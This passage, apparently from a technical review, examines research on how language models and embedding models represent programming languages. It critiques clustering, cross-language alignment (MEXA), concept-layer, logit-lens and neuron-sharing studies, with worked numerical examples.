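The bend is rarely this clear in real data. Schubert (2022) argues in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that the rule "severely lacks theoretic support" and that reviewers should reject conclusions drawn from it. K-means is a different clustering method from Ward's, but both try to minimise the same spread, so the objection applies here too. Yun and colleagues got six clusters from a curve they don't show, and five or seven might have been almost as good.

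The paper describes clustering "on the pairwise language similarity matrix" but doesn't explain how similarities became distances. This matters because Ward's method needs squared distances, and Murtagh and Legendre warn that ordinary distances can produce a very different tree. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so one minus the similarity would work as a squared distance, and rescaling the scores linearly would not change the order of the merges. The tree could be different if the software squared those values again or if the undisclosed rescaling wasn't linear.

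The silhouette coefficient measures how well the finished clusters are separated. For each language, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With two clusters in the example, C has a = 2 and b = (8 + 12)/2 = 10, so its silhouette is 0.8. The silhouettes of Java, Python and Ruby are 0.75, 0.43 and 0.64. The average of all four is about 0.65. If Java were clustered with Python and Ruby instead, its average distance to them would be 8 and its distance to C only 2, so its silhouette would be −0.75.

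### The six clusters

Applied to the nineteen languages, the method gave these groups:

| Members | Name or description given by Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|
| C, C++, Java, Swift | the C family |
| Rust, JavaScript, Dart, Go, Kotlin, PHP | modern multi-paradigm languages |
| Visual Basic, Python, AppleScript | scripting languages |
| Ruby, Raku | dynamic, expressive syntax and metaprogramming |
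| Fortran, Pascal | numerical computing and teaching |
| Haskell, Scala | functional programming and rigorous types |

The average silhouette was 0.41. Yun and colleagues take this as a sign of "clear separability", which is generous, since by a common rule of thumb an average above 0.25 is weak, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.7 strong. High values are harder to reach with high-dimensional vectors, so 0.41 isn't a bad result, but some of the languages probably lie near the border between two clusters.

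The paper also uses the silhouette as evidence that the families are stable, but the silhouette only measures how well separated the clusters are in one set of snippets. A well-separated cluster can still disappear in another set. To test stability, one could split the 100 snippets for each feature in half and cluster each half separately, or repeat the clustering with one feature left out at a time, but the paper reports neither test.

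The researchers named and described the clusters after seeing them, and some of the descriptions mention things the snippets were not meant to contain. They describe the second cluster partly by its support for concurrency (running several computations at once), citing Go's goroutines and the `async` and `await` keywords, and they use metaprogramming to describe Ruby and Raku. None of the 21 features is about concurrency or metaprogramming, so although these similarities may be real, they are unlikely to be why the vectors were close.

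The scripting cluster could reflect English-like wording as much as scripting. Visual Basic is the closest language to English, and when the researchers ranked ten of the languages by similarity to English for a later experiment, AppleScript came first and Python second. Visual Basic also fits the scripting label badly, since Yun and colleagues describe the group as dynamically typed and interpreted, and modern Visual Basic need not be either.

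Swift is a surprising member of the C family because it doesn't need semicolons and no longer has a three-part `for` loop. JavaScript, Dart and PHP use semicolons and have this loop, but they are in the second cluster. Something other than the most familiar marks of C syntax must separate the two groups, but the paper doesn't report which features contributed most to the split.

### One author and twenty-one features

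GPT-4o wrote this collection, so the code reflects its habits rather than those of thousands of programmers. One of the paper's examples defines an integer as `int_var = 42` in Python, `intVar = 42` in Ruby, `$intVar = 42;` in PHP and `int intVar = 42;` in Dart. Ruby programmers would normally write `int_var`, as in Python. GPT-4o's choice makes the Ruby snippet more like the PHP and Dart ones. If GPT-4o often did this, it would have moved Ruby away from Python for a reason unrelated to either language.

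The prompt might encourage this kind of borrowing. It lists C++, Java and JavaScript first and asks for the same functionality in every language, so GPT-4o may have written the less common languages partly as translations of the popular ones. GPT-4o also can't return 1,900 snippets in one reply, and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers divided the request or kept the snippets matched between replies. The experts checked syntax and function, but not whether a programmer in the language would write the code that way.

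Another problem is that some of the languages lack the chosen features. The study required 100 class definitions and 100 examples of inheritance for every language, including C, which has neither. A C programmer can imitate inheritance by putting one data structure inside another, but this workaround is not typical C. Haskell has a `class` keyword, but it declares a set of operations that several types can support, rather than a class in the object-oriented sense. Haskell also has no built-in `while` loop, and C has no exceptions and no standard set or map type.

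For these languages, part of the vector therefore represents attempts to imitate other languages. Imitating Java's classes in C might bring C closer to Java, while the unusual code needed for a `while` loop in Haskell might push Haskell further from the other languages. Haskell's mean of 0.17 probably reflects real differences in syntax, but some of the gap may come from including code that Haskell programmers rarely write.

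The features also count equally, so inheritance has as much influence as variable definition, which is far more common in most code. ACCU's *Programming language similarity based on their traits*, a blog post on building language trees from features such as shared keywords, suggests that weighting features by how often they occur in source code might give a more applicable tree. Yun and colleagues could test this without writing any new snippets. They acknowledge that their features may not capture every property of a language, but don't report how the clusters change with different weights.

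Snippet length may also affect the results, as program length may have in the competition solutions that Diera and colleagues compared. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10 words, then to longer stretches of up to 150. With BGE, one of the embedding models that Yun and colleagues used, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.45 to 0.61 as the texts got longer. With another model, mpnet, it hardly changed. Code is different from Reddit comments, but the pipeline doesn't correct for length, so a language with longer snippets could appear more central for that reason alone.

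### Embedding models and code models

Yun and colleagues repeated the embedding step with UniXcoder and BGE, a family of text embedding models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). They report "highly similar clustering structures" for these two models and ada-002. The three models differ in design and training, so the result is good evidence that the clusters are not specific to ada-002. The UniXcoder result is especially useful because that model was trained to align programming languages, which might have blurred the groups.

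The evidence would be stronger if the paper measured agreement between the three trees and reported whether Go came first in each. If Go's lead was narrow, another model could easily rank a different language first. When Tacheny compared six embedding models on English sentences, any two models disagreed in 8% to 15% of cases about which of two sentence pairs was more similar. The three models behind the trees were also given the same GPT-4o snippets, so their agreement can't rule out effects of the snippets or the features.

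BGE doesn't explain the low scores either. According to BAAI's *bge-base-en* (2023), the documentation for an early version, cosines fall roughly between 0.6 and 1, and only their relative order matters. The published formula would convert that range to 0.8–1.

The paper is inconsistent about what kind of model produced the vectors. The introduction refers to a multilingual code model and the limitations section to GPT-4o, but the method section names OpenAI's embedding model and mentions GPT-4o only as the model that wrote the snippets. This matters because embedding models learn to give related texts similar vectors, while code-writing models learn to predict the next token, so the two could well group the languages differently.

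OpenAI's page for ada-002, *text-embedding-ada-002*, lists it as an "older embedding model". The same snippets might cluster less strongly in the newer embedding models that match programs well across languages.

Yun and colleagues later fine-tuned StarCoderBase and Llama 2 and used Qwen2.5-Coder for translation, but they took no hidden states from these models. The six clusters therefore show how embedding models place the snippets, not how the code-writing models group languages internally.

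## Matching the same program across languages inside the model

Unlike the embedding models behind the nineteen-language tree, CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B can write code. Kargaran and colleagues looked inside both. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code, and trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens of general text and code. The researchers checked whether a snippet in one language was closer to its translation than to any other snippet, rather than comparing whole languages.

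Their measure, MEXA, comes from research on natural languages. In *MEXA*, Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) used it to estimate how well models trained mostly on English handle other languages, by matching sentences with their English translations. The scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with results on multiple-choice tests in those languages. The programming study uses the 581 parallel snippets from GeeksforGeeks to match all 21 pairs of C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python, rather than matching every language to one fixed reference, as the earlier work did with English.

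### How the score works

At each layer, the embedding of a snippet with T tokens is the position-weighted average of its hidden states h₁ to h_T:

e = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_T h_T, where w_t = t / (1 + 2 + … + T)

With three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

For n snippets in two languages, let cᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between snippet i in the first language and snippet j in the second. The values cᵢᵢ then belong to translations. The score is the share of snippets for which cᵢᵢ is higher than everything else in its row and column:

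MEXA = (1/n) Σ I(cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i)

Here I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three programs have these similarities:

| | Python 1 | Python 2 | Python 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Java 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Java 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The first and third programs pass. The second fails because Java 2 is closer to Python 1 (0.8) than to its own translation, Python 2 (0.75). The match is correct when starting from Python 2, since 0.75 is the highest value in that column, but a program has to pass in both directions. The score is therefore 2/3.

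Some researchers test matches in only one direction. *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on translated programs, counts how often a program's nearest neighbour in another language is its translation. In the example, this gives 2/3 starting from Java but 3/3 starting from Python. MEXA gives the same score whichever language comes first.

High scores are very unlikely to arise by chance. If the similarities were random, each translation would have a 1 in 2n − 1 chance of having the highest similarity, or 1 in 1,161 for n = 581 snippets. The margin doesn't matter, so Java 2 would still fail if its similarity to its translation were 0.1. A tie also counts as a failure, so if two programs contain an identical snippet in one language, neither copy can pass.

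### C# first, Python last

C# had the best overall alignment across the layers of both models, but Kargaran and colleagues describe the difference between the C-family languages and Java as minimal. Python had the lowest alignment. The keys to the two plots appear to list the languages by score. For CodeLlama, the order is C#, C, Java, C++, JavaScript, PHP and Python. The order for Llama 3.1 is the same, except that Java comes before C.

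The average score reached about 0.9 late in the network, whereas Yin and colleagues place the layers with the most shared meaning in the middle. At 0.9, roughly 520 of the 581 snippets are matched to their translations, so the leading languages can differ only slightly. If the snippets were independent, the standard error for a single pair of languages would be about 0.012, but many come from the same programs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The study reports no error margins, and C#'s narrow lead might not hold in a different sample. C# led in both models, but this is only limited reassurance because both were tested on the same snippets.

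PHP and Python each matched best with JavaScript, not C#. All three languages are dynamically typed, which could explain the match. This doesn't establish a scripting family, because JavaScript could still be closer to C# or Java than to PHP or Python. Checking that would take all 21 pairwise scores, and the paper prints none of them. The study's public repository, *code-specific-neurons* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025), contains the snippets and the notebook that computes the scores, so others could calculate them.

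Kargaran and colleagues see the high alignment of C# and C++ as a sign of the influence of popular languages. But popularity is a weak explanation, because Python has the lowest alignment even though they describe it as the language that existing models know best.

Llama 3.1 scored higher than CodeLlama for every pair, even though CodeLlama was built for code. The researchers did not find this surprising, because the newer general models also write better code. The two models differ in training data, training length and tokenizer, so the comparison can't show why Llama 3.1 scored higher.

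Wu and colleagues tested the effect of training more cleanly by fine-tuning copies of Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions plus 142,000 solutions to programming problems. One version was trained on code in a single language. The other two were trained on code in eight languages, one with every problem solved in all eight and the other with each problem solved in only one. The researchers matched 312 new programs across Go, PHP and Ruby, three languages absent from the fine-tuning code. Training on eight languages improved the matching, and solving every problem in all eight improved it further. Alignment between two languages therefore depends partly on what else a model has learned, and a ranking from two Llama models may not hold for others.

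### Far apart but well aligned

MEXA measures something different from the similarity of language vectors, so two languages can be perfectly aligned even when their vectors are far apart. Suppose a sorting program and a searching program have the Java embeddings (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0), and the Python embeddings (3, 4, 12) and (4, −3, 12), which differ only in the third coordinate. Each Java program then has a cosine of 25/65, or about 0.38, with its Python translation and 0 with the other Python program. Every translation is the best match, so MEXA is 1. But the language vectors, (3.5, 0.5, 0) and (3.5, 0.5, 12), have a cosine of only 0.28.

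Conversely, a third language with its sorting program at (4, −3, 0) and its searching program at (3, 4, 0) would have the same language vector as Java. But each program would match the wrong partner, so MEXA would be 0.

To see why an offset matters so little, let aᵢ be the embedding of a Java program and bⱼ that of a Python program. Adding an offset d to every Python embedding changes their dot product to

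aᵢ · (bⱼ + d) = aᵢ · bⱼ + aᵢ · d

The extra term aᵢ · d doesn't change the order of the Python candidates for a given Java program, because it is the same for each of them. When matching a Python program to Java candidates, the term can differ between candidates and change their order. The offset can also affect cosine similarity by changing the vectors' lengths. In the example above, the offset changes no matches because it is perpendicular to the original embeddings, which all have the same length. In a real model, it may change a few.

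The distance Yun and colleagues find between Python and Java mainly reflects this offset. Python's low MEXA scores are a separate finding, since a language could be far from the others and still match them well. Similarly, C#'s lead in alignment doesn't contradict Go's lead in average similarity, and Go wasn't among the seven languages tested for alignment.

In the 2024 study, matching predicted performance in natural languages better than raw similarity did. Kargaran and colleagues compared 116 languages with English in an early Gemma model from Google. Languages whose translations had high cosines with English also tended to have high cosines for unrelated sentences (a correlation of 0.92). The cosines of translations correlated at 0.77 with scores on a reading test, while MEXA correlated at 0.93. In the first Llama model, the correlations with test scores were 0.65 and 0.84. No one has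 yet shown that MEXA predicts performance equally well for programming languages, and seven languages would be too few to show it convincingly.

Crowded embeddings can still cause trouble because some become hubs, which are close to many others. The 2024 paper argues that MEXA avoids this problem because it doesn't use the cosine values directly. That seems too strong, since a snippet still fails if it is closer to a hub than to its own translation. In the table above, Java 2 is closer to Python 1 than to its own translation. A few hubs among the Python snippets could lower Python's scores even if most of its code were well aligned.

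### Shared names and comments

The GeeksforGeeks versions of a program share variable names, and Kargaran and colleagues note that they usually also have the same comments in the same order. To score well, a model only has to tell 581 snippets apart, and one unusual name may be enough. If only one program has a variable called `sieve`, a model could match all seven versions by that word without representing their loops or conditions in a shared way.

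The paper doesn't specify whether the comments stayed in the snippets. If they did, they could make matching much easier, because the same English sentence would appear in both languages. Models can use comments. In *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026), adding model-written comments to 1,205 uncommented programs led to significantly more successful translations, although some of the gain may have come from repeated attempts.

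Another possibility is that the models have memorized the pages. GeeksforGeeks is public, so both Llama models may well have trained on it. High alignment on this site's code might not extend to code that no one has published in several languages.

There are also reasons to think that names aren't the whole explanation. Snippets from the same program often share variable names, so a model that relied on names alone would confuse them. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It trained detectors to recognise a variable's role from hidden states, such as whether it steps through a sequence. Accuracy was the chance of ranking a correct example above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. Giving the variables neutral names lowered accuracy by at most 0.017, to about 0.88, while a detector that used only the names fell from 0.60 to 0.49. The hidden states must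 therefore contain information about roles that doesn't come from the variable's own name. But the test left the other names and the comments in place, and it didn't involve matching programs across languages.

Results for one model may not apply to another. Sun and colleagues found that the same edits to a program can have very different effects on embedding models with similar search performance, even when the edits don't change what the program does.

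Independently written programs are much harder to match. Diera and colleagues took solutions to 100 competition problems in nine languages and, for each solution, searched for one to the same problem in another language. Before each search, they rotated both languages' embeddings to fit those of a third language, using rotations found from other problems. They scored the searches as Utpala and colleagues did, except that a first place earned 1 instead of 100. The average score was between 0.19 and 0.22, depending on the third language, compared with about 0.05 for random ordering.

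Since a search scores 1 when it ranks the right solution first, at most 22% of these searches can have done so. A two-way measure like MEXA could be no higher here, but it is about 0.9 on GeeksforGeeks. Different models are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because CodeLlama 7B was one of the three models in the average. Shared names probably explain part of it. Competitors may also solve the same problem with different algorithms, the rotation may lose information, and Diera and colleagues used whole programs and a plain average of hidden states.

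Shared names might raise every score without changing the order of the languages. The order could have a simpler source in the text itself, as the start of a typical loop shows:

| Language | Loop |
|---|---|
| C, C++, C#, Java | `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)` |
| JavaScript | `for (let i = 0; i < n; i++)` |
| PHP | `for ($i = 0; $i < $n; $i++)` |
| Python | `for i in range(n):` |

Each successive line in the table has less in common with the first. The MEXA scores appear to follow the same order, with the four C-like languages almost level at the top, then JavaScript, PHP and Python. This single loop doesn't prove anything about the 581 snippets, but it shows that a ranking like this doesn't require any deep grouping of languages.

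Two checks would help separate the explanations. The first is to remove the comments, give the variables different names in each language and recompute the scores. The second is to calculate the same score from the word overlap between two snippets, without a model. If word overlap also put C# first and Python last, the model's ranking would be weak evidence of shared structure inside the network. Diera and colleagues ran this kind of check on code and English descriptions, and found that word overlap did not explain their ranking. Java shared the most words with English but was among the languages furthest from it in the models. The result could differ for pairs of programming languages, which share symbols and layout as well as words.

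### Go, Ruby and Rust

The GeeksforGeeks data has no Go, Ruby or Rust, so the test can't show where they fit among the other languages. The researchers' separate search for language-specific neurons includes all three, but it uses unrelated files rather than translations. The researchers suggest having a stronger model write parallel programs in more languages and checking them with unit tests. The variable names would still need to be chosen independently in each language, since a model translating a program may copy them.

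The missing languages also affect how the included ones rank. Four of the seven are C-like languages with static types, so three of the six languages compared with C# are similar to it. Python has no similar language in the set, and Ruby, the language closest to it in the study by Diera and colleagues, is not included.

Suppose that C, C++, C# and Java form one family and the scripting languages JavaScript, PHP and Python form another, and that alignment scores are 0.95 for every pair within a family and 0.85 for every other pair. C# would average 0.90 across its pairs, and Python 0.88. Replacing C and C++ with two more scripting languages, Ruby and Perl, would lower C#'s average to 0.87 and raise Python's to 0.92, even though the score between C# and Python would still be 0.85.

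## What each layer carries

Kargaran and colleagues found that code in different languages was easier to match in some layers than in others. Yin and colleagues used HumanEval-X programs to examine each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64. They were looking for what they call concept layers, where programs that do the same thing should have similar embeddings whatever their language or variable names, and details of syntax should be hard to read from the hidden states.

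### Renaming, translation and syntax

In the first test, the researchers replaced the names of a function's variables, parameters and fields with random strings of two to seven characters, so that `total += price` might become `k3x += qb7`. They left keywords and library names alone and kept only the functions that still passed their unit tests. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states into an embedding and measured the cosine similarity between the original function and the renamed one. The second test made the same comparison between a function and its translation into another programming language.

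In both tests, similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of the Llama model and layers 31 to 43 of the Qwen model. Some curves for translations peaked slightly earlier. The Llama range is in the second quarter of the model, while the Qwen range is around or just past the middle.

The third test used syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of a program. For example, `i < 10` might be a comparison inside a loop inside a function. Yin and colleagues labelled each token with the type of its node in the tree, then trained a linear classifier for every layer to predict this label from the token's hidden state. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and rose again towards the final layers. Both minima lie within the ranges of layers where similarity was high, which the researchers take to be the concept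 layers.

The high accuracy in early layers doesn't require parsing. The token `for` nearly always belongs to a loop, and in an early layer its hidden state is still mostly the token's own vector. The later drop could therefore mean that the token's identity, rather than its grammatical role, has become harder to read. Yin and colleagues don't report how accurate a classifier would be given only the token.

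*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing the same keyword in two roles, such as a `for` that begins a Python loop and a `for` inside a string, comment or variable name. Linear classifiers told the two apart with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. This task is easier than naming the exact node type, and the model is related to the one Yin and colleagues used but smaller. Still, the result suggests that the middle layers keep a good deal of syntax.

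The middle layers also encode which programming language a program is written in. Diera and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the language from averaged hidden states, and accuracy was close to perfect at almost every layer of all three models they studied. Programs with the same function may be close together in the concept layers, but their languages can still be distinguished there, so Yin and colleagues' description of these layers as a "universal, logic-centered representation" is too strong.

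The similarity scores also lack a baseline. Unrelated programs can have high cosines too, so a high score between translations needs to be compared with the score between mismatched programs, and Yin and colleagues describe no such comparison. However, in CodeLlama, unrelated programs were least similar around the middle layers. Diera and colleagues did not test whether Llama 3.1 behaves the same way, but if it does, a general rise in similarity can't explain why the scores for translations peak there.

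Yin and colleagues also found fairly high similarity in the early layers. The middle layers differ because they combine high similarity with low accuracy on the syntax test, so identifying them as concept layers depends heavily on a test that may be measuring token identity.

### Clone detection

Clone detection provides better evidence that the middle layers represent what programs do. A clone here is a pair of programs that do the same thing with different code. The test also includes pairs that aren't clones, so it provides the comparison that the similarity scores lack.

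Yin and colleagues took pairs from a benchmark based on CodeNet and called a pair a clone if the cosine of its embeddings exceeded a threshold, which they chose using separate data. They scored each layer by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported clones that are real) with recall (the share of real clones found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best layer in Llama 3.1 8B was layer 9, with an F1 of 0.823. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B it was layer 38, with an F1 of about 0.86. Both are among the proposed concept layers. Asking the models directly whether two programs were equivalent gave an F1 of 0.684 for Llama and 0.768 for Qwen. These are weak baselines, because if half the pairs were clones, calling every pair a clone would give an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1).

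The comparison between layers is more informative than the comparison with prompting, because only the layer changes. Diera and colleagues found a similar pattern with different data. They trained linear classifiers to predict the topics of competition problems from hidden states, and accuracy in CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B peaked about 50% to 60% of the way through the layers. Information about a program's function seems easiest to read in the middle layers, though the exact layers vary. Yin and colleagues report one clone-detection score per layer for all pairs together, so we can't tell from these results which languages are closest to each other in the concept layers.

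### Reading words from the middle layers

Cosine similarity shows how close two hidden states are, but not what they contain. The logit lens is a way to translate a hidden state into words. A model normally turns only its last hidden state into next-token probabilities, by rescaling it and multiplying it by a matrix W that has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

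scores = LayerNorm(h) W

A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose there were no rescaling and the vocabulary had only two tokens, `range` with the column (1, 1) and `..` with the column (−1, 2). A middle-layer hidden state of (2, 1) gives them scores of 3 and 0, so `range` gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e⁰), or about 0.95. If the last hidden state is (0, 2), the scores are 2 and 4, and `..` gets a probability of 0.88. The model would most likely write `..`, although the middle-layer state favored `range`.

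Kargaran and colleagues saw something like this when CodeLlama 7B translated a `for` loop from Java to Rust, which writes a range of numbers as `0..10`. The middle layers decoded to words such as `range`, `interval`, `until` and `ten`, none of which is a keyword in either language. `until` fits because Rust's `0..10` stops before 10.

In their main experiment, CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 translated code between every pair of the seven GeeksforGeeks languages, in both directions. Each prompt contained four short translated examples, such as Java's `public int value = 5;` and Python's `value = 5`, followed by a snippet to translate. After each prediction, the researchers supplied the correct token so that an early mistake couldn't affect later predictions. At every layer, they took the ten most probable tokens and looked them up in an English word list and in lists of keywords and built-in names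 for 22 programming languages.

In the first half of the network, all of these words had probabilities near zero. From about layer 15, the probabilities of English words and programming keywords rose sharply and exceeded that of the correct token. The correct token overtook them in later layers. English was the most prominent language. Among the programming languages, the output language ranked first, followed by C++ and C#, and the input language had less influence.

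C++ and C# rank high, but this is weak evidence that they are central, because their keyword lists are among the longest. If the decoded tokens were keywords drawn at random, a language with 100 keywords on its list would get twice as many matches as one with 50. Many keywords also appear on several lists, so a `while` decoded during translation into Java would also count for C++, C# and English. Kargaran and colleagues mention the size of the lists but don't correct for it.

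Each language's match count could be corrected for the number of matches expected from random tokens. English needs the same correction because its word list is far longer than any keyword list. The lists also omit most variable names, symbols and numbers, which make up many of the correct tokens, so the method describes only part of what the layers contain.

Diera and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt C++'s second place. In the middle layers of the three models they studied, Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English problem descriptions, while Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest. If the middle layers favour English and the languages most like it, we would not expect C++ to rank second.

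The logit lens and the similarity tests also point to different parts of Llama 3.1 8B. Yin and colleagues' concept layers end at layer 15, roughly where English words and keywords first become probable. Kargaran and colleagues place what they call the model's concept space mostly in the second half of the network. The earlier layers may represent a program's function in a form that doesn't correspond to any single token, in which case the logit lens would miss it.

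The prominence of English fits the semantic hub hypothesis, which Wu, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this hypothesis, a model represents different languages, and other kinds of input such as code, in a shared space close to its dominant language. According to Kargaran and colleagues, the hypothesis was tested on code only for Python, in Llama 2, with a few chosen cases. In one case, where Python uses a comma and English would use "and", the middle layers' representations were closer to "and" than to "or" or "not". This links Python to English but provides little evidence about how programming languages relate to one another.

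### Attention heads that track variable types

A model could handle a concept such as a variable's type with separate components for each language or with the same ones for all. *Beyond Syntax*, by North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, looked for shared components among the attention heads of Llama 2 7B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B. Attention heads are the parallel units within each attention step, and each has its own weights for deciding which tokens to take information from.

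The researchers looked for attention heads that move information from a variable's type to its name. In Java's `int x`, such a head would move information about `int` to `x`. These models look only at earlier tokens, so in Go, where the type comes after the name, as in `var x int`, the information can only reach a later use of `x`. The researchers generated simple programs in Python, Java and Go, and kept only heads whose strongest attention went from the name to its type in every example in all three languages. They found such heads in each model.

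They then tested whether the type information had the same form in each language. For this they trained small neural networks to predict a variable's type from the activity of these heads at its name. The networks were perfectly accurate on the language they were trained on and also worked on the other two. A second set, trained on the full hidden state, gave similar results. Finally, the researchers set the output of the shared heads to zero and ran the second set again without retraining it:

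| Model | Python, heads off | Java, heads off | Go, heads off | Other languages, heads on | Other languages, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The first three score columns give each classifier's accuracy on its own training language, which was 1.00 before the heads were switched off. The last two columns average the six combinations in which the test and training languages differed.

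With the heads on, a classifier trained on one language worked almost perfectly on the others in two of the three models, so the type information must take largely the same form across languages. Switching the heads off roughly halved this transfer, but classifiers trained on Java still did well on Java. This suggests that the model also holds type information in a form specific to Java. Other heads could easily supply it, since a Java type usually comes directly before the name.

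Accuracy on Python fell in every model, and North and colleagues suggest, as an idea for further work, that models might convert other languages into something like Python before processing them. This is hard to assess because they don't report switching off other heads for comparison. Removing any group of heads changes the hidden states, so a classifier trained on normal hidden states may fail even if the type information is still there.

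These results show components shared by three languages but don't sort the languages into families. In Pythia, the classifier trained on Go scored 0.99 on Python but only 0.72 on Java, even though Go and Java both use braces and static types. The tests also cover only variable types. The paper's abstract mentions function scope, but the researchers leave it to future work.

### Shared directions, neurons and features

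Type information that transfers between languages can also change what a model writes. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, asked StarCoderBase-1B to fill in missing types in Python and TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type annotations. They started with types the model predicted correctly, then made harmless edits, such as renaming a variable, until the model got them wrong. They subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong predictions from the average for the correct ones, and could correct the model by adding the difference to its hidden states. This worked best in the middle and later layers.

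When the edits had renamed types, a direction computed from TypeScript corrected 85% of the Python errors, compared with 90% for one computed from Python and 10% for a random direction. Transfer was weaker with all kinds of edits combined, where the TypeScript direction corrected 27% of the Python errors, the Python direction 36% and a random one 16%. The model therefore shares at least part of its type prediction between the two languages. However, both languages let programmers mix typed and untyped code, so the result might not hold for a language such as Haskell.

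Wilam looked for shared neurons in a less similar pair, Python and Rust, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each construct, Wilam kept the neurons that were active in every prompt where a keyword played its proper role, then removed those that were also active when the keyword appeared in a string, comment or name. The sharing score is the number of neurons common to the Python and Rust sets divided by the size of the smaller set. For example, sets of 100 and 200 neurons with 30 in common would score 0.3.

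| Construct | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 0.525 | 0.340 |
| Branching | 0.517 | 0.271 |
| Return | 0.503 | 0.177 |
| Type definition | 0.434 | 0.146 |
| Loop control | 0.330 | 0.289 |
| Module import | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| Function definition | 0.149 | 0.038 |

Iteration had the highest score in both models, and function definition had the lowest. Two languages can therefore share much of their machinery for loops but little of their machinery for functions, a difference that a single similarity score for the pair would not show.

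The size of the scores is harder to interpret because large sets of neurons overlap by chance. Wilam counts anything above 0.1 as shared, but if the larger set contained 30% of a layer's neurons, a random smaller set would score about 0.3. DeepSeek's higher scores may partly reflect larger sets. Wilam also tested whether switching off such neurons affected predictions, but only for Python in the Qwen model, where four of seven constructs gave clear results.

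The best layers for separating a construct from its keyword were around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, for both Python and Rust. The best layers in one model are therefore a poor guide to those in another, even when the models are of similar size.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these by rewriting a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to propose and test explanations of such features. One feature in layer 11 of Google's Gemma 2 2B was active for code that stops several threads from using the same data at once. It responded to `RLock` in Python, `mutex` in C++ and `synchronized` in Java, but not to a sentence about locking a door. Those three words have little text in common, so shared vocabulary can't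 explain why the feature responded to all of them.

Another feature, in a larger Gemma model, responded mainly to the text `IllegalArgument`, part of the name of a Java exception. These are individual examples chosen to illustrate a method, and nobody seems to have systematically counted how many features programming languages share.

How concentrated such mechanisms appear also depends on how researchers search for them. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of components that control whether a model writes Python or another language (Rust, C# or PHP). They measured the model's preference as the probability of tokens that typically begin code in the other language, minus the probability of tokens that typically begin Python code. They then copied the activity of selected components from a prompt in the other language into a Python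 prompt, and checked whether this shifted the preference more than copying the activity of the same number of random components.

When the search could keep up to 12 components, it found a group that outperformed random groups in 1 of 15 combinations of base model and language. When it could keep up to 40, it succeeded in 6 of the 15. The successful groups were in different layers in different models and had no common structure. Models may well share components for processing several languages without having a small group of components that controls which language they write.

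### Why alignment can rise while similarity falls

Two measures give different results for the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The similarity scores of Yin and colleagues are highest in layers 8 to 15 and then gradually fall. The MEXA scores of Kargaran and colleagues, which measure how often a program is closer to its translation than to any other program, keep rising until just before the last layer and then dip. Their only other dip is near the bottom of the network.

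The two results can both be right, since an offset between languages lowers cosines but need not change which program is closest. Suppose every embedding is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one common to all code with length k, one for the language with length d, and one for the individual program with length r. Suppose also that the two language parts are perpendicular to each other. If ρ is the cosine between two programs' individual parts, the cosine between their embeddings is

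cos = (k² + ρr²) / (k² + d² + r²)

If k, d and r are the same for every program, the order of the candidates in the other language depends only on ρ. For example:

| | k² | d² | r² | ρ, translation | ρ, other program | Cosine, translation | Cosine, other program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Upper layer | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

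The translation's similarity falls from 0.85 in the middle layer to 0.48 in the upper layer, yet the match fails in the middle layer and succeeds in the upper one. This is because the other program is slightly closer than the translation in the middle layer but farther away in the upper layer.

A growing language part is a plausible cause in a real model, because the upper layers have to prepare tokens that fit the output language. But nobody has measured these parts in Llama 3.1 8B, so the formula shows only that the two results are compatible.

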